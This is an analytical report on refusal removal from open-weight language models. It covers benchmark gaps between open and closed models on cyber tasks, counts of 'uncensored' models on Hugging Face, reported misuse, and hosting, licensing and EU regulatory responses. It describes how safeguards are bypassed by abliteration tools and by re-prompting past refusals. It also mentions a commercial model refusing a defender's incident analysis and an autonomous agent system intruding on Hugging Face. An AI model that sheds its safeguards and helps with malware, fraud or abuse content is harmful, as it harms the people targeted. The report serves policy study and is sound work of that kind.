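These tests measure what a model can do, not who uses it, so it is hard to judge from them whether defenders or attackers gain more from such a release. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as the model finds it, while defenders still have to write a fix and get everyone to install it. That seems a good reason to give defenders access first.

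### Why the same loss matters more in an abler model

Refusal removal has changed little since 2023, but it now exposes far more ability. In the safety-gap tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, the smallest and largest Llama models looked about equally safe before alteration, but afterwards the largest scored twice as high as the smallest.

How much ability an open-weight model exposes depends partly on how far it trails closed models. In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

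The estimate combines two kinds of test. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, at four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against company networks, it matched a top closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI gives less weight to the second result because it used fewer of these simulations, and because a model can stall when it plans poorly as well as when it lacks cybersecurity skill. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

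Safeguards hardly affected the measurements. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times. A full run of one network simulation cost about $85 with the closed models AISI used for comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices make it easier to repeat an attack that usually fails.

AISI treats the gap as preparation time. Once a closed model shows a new ability, defenders have until an open-weight model catches up to repair what they can, because after that the ability is available without the provider's controls:

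date of unguarded access ≈ release date of the closed model + gap

Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so if open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, an equivalent would arrive between August and November. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. On Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 had roughly matched that jump by the end of August, near the early end of the range.

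In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates the model's cyber capabilities well below those of the leading closed models. In a simulated network attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result applies to small, weakly protected systems.

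A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. CAISI's September assessment put GLM-5.3 only about four months behind, but Vonk reports that it scored 9.4 percent on ExploitGym, another cybersecurity benchmark, while the best US model scored 44.4 percent. Closed models were therefore still considerably more dangerous for cybersecurity if their safeguards failed, though their providers could respond to a failure.

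## Altered models in circulation and the controls that remain

Closed models give defenders a few months' warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. Altered copies of a new open-weight model appear much sooner. Three days after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a startup in Palo Alto launched a model built on them. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that the model lacks many of the usual safeguards and that the company advertises AI that "doesn't say no".

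Commercial products like this are unusual. Most altered models that researchers have found are free downloads, which individuals and small teams upload to Hugging Face.

### Counting the copies

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for repositories (the pages where users publish a model's files) whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. These were about 0.4 percent of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face at the time. One popular unaltered model, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen2.5, had 38.4 million downloads by itself.

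The search terms also included "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed", which a maker might use to describe a model without having removed any safeguards. Sokhansanj tested only 20 of the models, so the 8,608 are best described as models whose makers probably meant them to be less restricted.

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at models' origins as well as their descriptions, because many uploaders describe their models poorly but do name the model they started with or the data they trained it on. The researchers collected 17,104 models and linked each one to its parent models and training data. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and the same number as safeguarded, then trained a classifier to judge the rest from their descriptions and these links. The classifier was about 98.9 percent accurate on labelled models, compared with 74.2 percent for keyword matching.

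The classifier labeled 11,598 models uncensored. Lin and colleagues tested 84 of them with 55 harmful requests each and concluded that all 84 were uncensored. On average, these models responded to 69 percent of the requests without a refusal phrase, compared with 23 percent for 22 safeguarded models.

However, the study counts any model without proper safeguards as uncensored, including base models that never had refusal training. Only 548 of the 11,598 models came from refusal removal. The most downloaded model, with almost 20 million downloads, is an unaltered base model from the French company Mistral AI. Seven of the ten most downloaded are original releases from Mistral AI or EleutherAI, and they account for about 40 percent of all downloads in the study. The download figures are therefore a poor guide to the demand for altered copies.

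More recent counts rely on labels. In May 2026 NPR reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. It also cited research by the counterterrorism consortium NCITE, which found that abliterated models now outnumber those altered by other methods. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July, which includes models tagged as uncensored or with the name of a popular removal tool.

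| Source | Date of count | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models judged to lack safeguards, including base models | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories that matched a broad list of keywords | 8,608 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or made with one tool | Over 6,500 |

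The four figures in the last column don't form a series because the definitions changed, so they don't show that the number of altered models nearly halved in a year. NPR's comparison with 2024 is better evidence of a trend because it appears to use the same label for both years. Growth may not be steady, though. Sokhansanj found that new uploads rose fastest in late 2024 and had slowed by September 2025, possibly because developers were releasing fewer new models to alter.

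### What counts and downloads leave out

A single altered model can appear in these counts many times. Uploaders often publish several compressed versions, which store each weight less precisely to save memory. Lin and colleagues found that 8,647 of their 11,598 models, about 75 percent, were compressed, leaving 2,951 that were not. In Sokhansanj's data, one account, apparently run by one person who converts and republishes models in bulk, held 18.5 percent of the repositories.

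The duplicates still make altered models easier to use. More than half of the repositories in Sokhansanj's study contained files in a format designed for home computers. The most common model size was about 8 billion parameters, which takes up roughly 16 gigabytes and fits on a mid-range gaming graphics card. People seem to prefer the full versions when they can run them, since repositories labelled as compressed made up 47.5 percent of the total but only 10.1 percent of downloads. These shares are approximate because they are based on labels rather than inspection of the files.

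Counts also miss the copies made by people who remove a model's refusals at home and never upload the result to Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because some makers hide what they have done and the study searched only one platform.

Download figures can overstate or understate how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts downloads for each repository but doesn't publish how many people made them. A user who runs a model on a newly rented machine each day may download it every time, while a company can download it once and offer it to thousands of customers. Sokhansanj found no download figures for 837 of the 8,608 repositories.

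Even a perfect count of downloaders would not show what they did with the model, because a security researcher, a curious teenager and a fraudster each add one to the total.

### How published copies respond

Laboratory studies usually test copies that the researchers made themselves. Sokhansanj instead gave 50 requests to each of 20 altered models that anyone could download and to each of five unmodified models. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0 percent of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2 percent. Larger altered models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones.

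GPT-5 graded the answers for compliance, and its grades matched Sokhansanj's own on 99.7 percent of a sample of 300. Llama 3.3's grades matched on only 68.3 percent, so a different grader could have changed the result considerably.

The 61-point gap does not isolate the effect of the alterations, because most of the altered models had no matching original in the test and one of the five unmodified models already complied with 39 percent of the requests. The selection also favoured the largest and most recent model in each family that could run on local hardware, regardless of popularity, so the 80 percent figure is not an average for the models people download.

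Some of the requests were also harmless by most countries' standards. The set covered Chinese content rules as well as European ones, so a model that wrote a poem in praise of Taiwan's sovereignty was scored as unsafe. The results for requests for harmful instructions are more useful. Compliance with those rose from almost zero to more than 75 percent, though the study did not check whether the instructions would have worked.

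### Documented misuse and anecdote

The best evidence of what people do with uncensored models comes from services that run on them. Lin and colleagues began with 853 websites that advertised uncensored AI. They inspected settings pages, user discussions and network traffic to identify the sites' models, and confirmed that 52 sites ran on uncensored open models. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play, 15 offered uncensored chat, 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 offered erotic stories. Some offered more than one of these services.

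In the most serious case, a role-play service with more than 14,000 active users had renamed two uncensored models to hide their origin. Journalists had already reported that users' prompts there described child sexual abuse. The service prohibited such prompts and had begun removing them, but some users found ways around the rules.

The paper's abstract refers to "hundreds of malicious applications", but its results support only 57. The researchers put 43 of the websites in categories they considered malicious, along with 14 of the 229 open-source programs they found on the code-sharing site GitHub. They describe most of the other programs as benign. Most of the 57 applications offer erotic role-play, which is legal between adults in many countries and has little to do with what most people mean by cybercrime.

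The researchers found 32 posts about uncensored models on three criminal forums, which is less evidence than the paper's title might suggest. Twenty advertised applications, and the other 12 mostly gave advice on building one. Advertisers claimed that at least two of the applications ran on GPT-J, an old base model with no refusals to remove.

Other reports are anecdotes, as NPR notes. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, found someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. NPR doesn't report which model the person used, what it answered or whether the claim was true. Alice, which sells AI security services, provided an example from a cybercrime forum, where someone recommended a refusal-removal tool to a user who wanted AI to make scam calls. Several people on X said they had made pornography with altered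 models.

Uploaders' own claims deserve similar caution. Stokel-Walker found an altered copy of GLM-5.3 whose makers claimed it had produced working ransomware in tests, but they had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Research offers some support for the idea that altered models can help produce malware. Sokhansanj cites researchers who wrote basic malware with an uncensored model, then improved it with a more capable model that still had its safeguards. Although this was a demonstration rather than a crime, it suggests that an altered model may help an attacker even if it can't do the whole job.

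None of these accounts links a completed attack to an altered model. This is only weak evidence that such attacks haven't happened, because developers get no records of a model's use on a private computer, and investigators may never learn that an attacker used an altered model.

### The dispute over distribution

Critics of public distribution accept that a determined criminal can remove a model's refusals without help, but they worry about everyone else. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that freely available altered models are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He sees a large difference between a criminal altering a model alone and a platform offering an altered model to anyone. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, made a similar complaint about capable open-weight models in general and called abliterated ones "certainly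 problematic".

Download patterns give the critics some support. In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts supplied 60.6 percent of the downloads and 20 accounts supplied 85.8 percent. (The study's abstract gives the first figure for the top 5 percent of accounts, but the results make clear that it means the top five.) Sokhansanj takes this as a sign that making a reliable altered model requires skill and that users go to publishers with a reputation. Convenience could also explain much of it, since people who are able to alter a model themselves may still find it easier to download one.

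The critics' argument is weaker for small models now that the tools are better. The popular tool for removing guardrails can finish in as little as a few minutes, so taking down a small altered model would inconvenience many users without stopping them. By contrast, altering GLM-5.3, a very large model, cost Anthropic thousands of dollars in computing, an expense people avoid by downloading someone else's altered copy. Public distribution therefore probably adds the most risk for the most capable models, although anyone who downloads one still has to rent the hardware to run it.

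Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops the removal tool, rejects the idea that an altered model is made for crime. "It turns a model into an answering machine," he told Stokel-Walker. He compared AI to a search engine in comments to NPR and said criminal use comes with any tool. He also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language account of Stokel-Walker's reporting. Nobody has the usage data to confirm or refute that claim.

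Security work is the best practical example for those who defend unrestricted models. Woodward also accepts that such models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents, which had carried out tens of thousands of actions. Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, writes that the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, without success. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the company turned to GLM-5.2 after a commercial model refused.

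This incident is a good argument for open-weight models, but a weaker one for uncensored copies. Neither account suggests that Hugging Face altered GLM-5.2, and SaferAI and CAISI found that the original rarely refused cybersecurity tasks unless the request was openly malicious. Defenders who need an altered model, and police forces that want one to simulate an attack, could also get it through a restricted programme or make their own.

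Weidmann also told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what AI will and won't answer, which creates a "stifling intellectual climate". In his view, if only powerful people had unrestricted models, existing power structures would become permanent. The mixture of requests in Sokhansanj's test lends this argument some support, because a model that refuses to criticise a government's pandemic policy is "safe" under one country's rules and censored under another's. But the argument doesn't depend on removing every refusal at once, and a user who objects to political restrictions has no obvious need for a model that will also plan a fraud.

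Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits of models without safeguards don't outweigh the risks. 何 reports that Flick also stresses that whoever releases such a model loses control of it. Andrew Arditi, whose research made it practical to remove refusals, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn". According to 何, Arditi would like a middle course between complete developer control and almost no restrictions, where people could customise a model without removing all its safeguards. Sokhansanj makes a similar suggestion and argues that fewer people would want a fully uncensored model if models adapted to the values of a community or a person.

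A middle course might reduce ordinary demand, but it would not affect people who want the dangerous answers. It would also need something other than the weights to keep the remaining refusals in place.

### Hosting rules

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for any of these, but Lin and colleagues treat uploading an uncensored model as a violation in itself. The company's decisions in autumn 2026 did not settle which reading is correct.

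In early October, Hugging Face took down an altered copy of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. In November, the same uploader still had another altered copy of the model on the site. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and the uploader claimed that it refused 7.5 percent of harmful requests. The site also had an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1, and other accounts continued to offer models openly described as built for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

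If the wording of the advertisement made the difference, the rule is easy to evade. An uploader can publish the same weights under a blander name, and the model will answer the same requests. A rule based on behaviour would be harder to evade, but Hugging Face would have to test models to apply it. Lin and colleagues report that its moderators act on complaints and don't search for uncensored models. Only 16.5 percent of the models in their study carried the site's label for content unsuitable for all audiences.

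Hugging Face has had similar trouble with image generators, where its rules are clearer. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models, easily found by reporters, for making pornographic images of female celebrities, which breach the company's ban on sexual content made without consent. The company removed some such tools after press investigations in 2025, but Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found many others in 2026. Most of the users named in the earlier investigation still seemed to have accounts.

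A platform's rules apply only on that platform. When Civitai, another platform for sharing AI models, banned models that imitated real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Language models also spread between platforms, often without being banned first. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the uncensored models they studied, or 33 percent, on at least one of five other platforms. Of these, 1,670 were on ModelScope, even though the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models there, according to Sokhansanj.

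Removal can still make altered models harder to find, especially for people who don't know where else to look. Because 20 accounts supply most of the downloads, a platform could have a large effect by focusing on a few uploaders. For example, it could ask them to verify who downloads the most capable models, instead of only asking users to accept conditions. The effect might not last. Weidmann told NPR he is already preparing to keep his tool available if platforms take altered models down.

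Lin and colleagues also want companies that rent out computers or sell fine-tuning to check customers' training data more strictly. This could catch some harmful adapters, but not refusal removal, which requires no fine-tuning, or anyone who uses their own computer.

### Licences

A licence sets the terms on which a developer lets other people use a model. Some licences allow almost anything. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, which allows anyone to modify a model and republish it, including commercially. Other licences restrict how people may use the model, as Meta's Llama licences do, or forbid commercial use.

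A licence binds the people who take a model under its terms. In practice the developer has to enforce it, which means knowing about the breach, identifying the person responsible and thinking the case worth pursuing. Lin and colleagues found that 25 of the 52 uncensored web services were using models commercially in breach of their licences. These were public businesses, many with paying customers, so they should have been among the easiest offenders to find.

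Copies of a model can also be available without the conditions attached to the original. Some developers require users to log in and agree to terms before downloading a model. Sokhansanj notes that third parties who republish these models on Hugging Face don't necessarily ask for the same credentials, so a user can get the weights without dealing with the developer.

A developer that wins in court gets a judgment against only one person or company. The court can order the defendant to stop using the model and delete it, but other people will still have their copies. Someone willing to commit fraud is also unlikely to worry about breaking a software licence.

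### European rules for people who modify models

The European Union's AI Act gives duties to providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is broadly whoever develops such a model and places it on the EU market, which can include publishing it for download. Someone who modifies another developer's model can become a provider too. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 apply this to modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of when that happens, they use the amount of computing:

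computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original

Under the guidelines, a modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, the most capable class, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Refusal removal and adapters normally use far less compute. According to Vonk, Anthropic needed about 2,200 hours of GPU time to alter GLM-5.3. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the top speed of a common data-centre GPU, that comes to about 8 × 10²¹ operations, which is about a quarter of the lower substitute threshold and less than a four-hundredth of the higher one. Altering a smaller model takes much less compute.

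The amount of computing used is a reasonable way to identify someone who has made a model substantially more capable, since that usually takes a lot of training, but a poor way to identify someone who has removed safeguards, which takes very little. The Commission presents its computing threshold as an indication, so it could in principle decide that an alteration that took little computing had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. A person who uploads an altered copy has little reason to expect this if the only number in the guidelines is a threshold far above the computing they used.

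Modifiers who do become providers have duties that cover only their modification, such as documenting what they changed and what data they added. If the model has systemic risk, they have stricter duties to assess and reduce risk. The Commission would also have to find the person responsible, and Hugging Face does not require uploaders to identify themselves. Sokhansanj could identify one prolific uploader only through British company records, and only tentatively.

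The original developer keeps its own duties under the Act. For a model with systemic risk, these include assessing and reducing the risk, which the developer can do most effectively before it publishes the weights. The Act also allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall can't remove copies people have already saved.

Authorities have more options when someone offers an altered model as a public service, because the service has a web address and often customers and a payment company. Pressure from payment companies led Civitai to ban its models of real people, so such pressure can work even where the law is unclear. Uncensored models were rare on mainstream services in 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one among 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models.

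Laws against a harmful act apply to private users too, whichever model they used, but these laws don't always cover the people who supply the tools. When Transformer investigated deepfake pornography in 2025, sharing sexual images of people without their consent was illegal in the United States and Britain, but neither country had explicitly banned distributing models made to produce such images.
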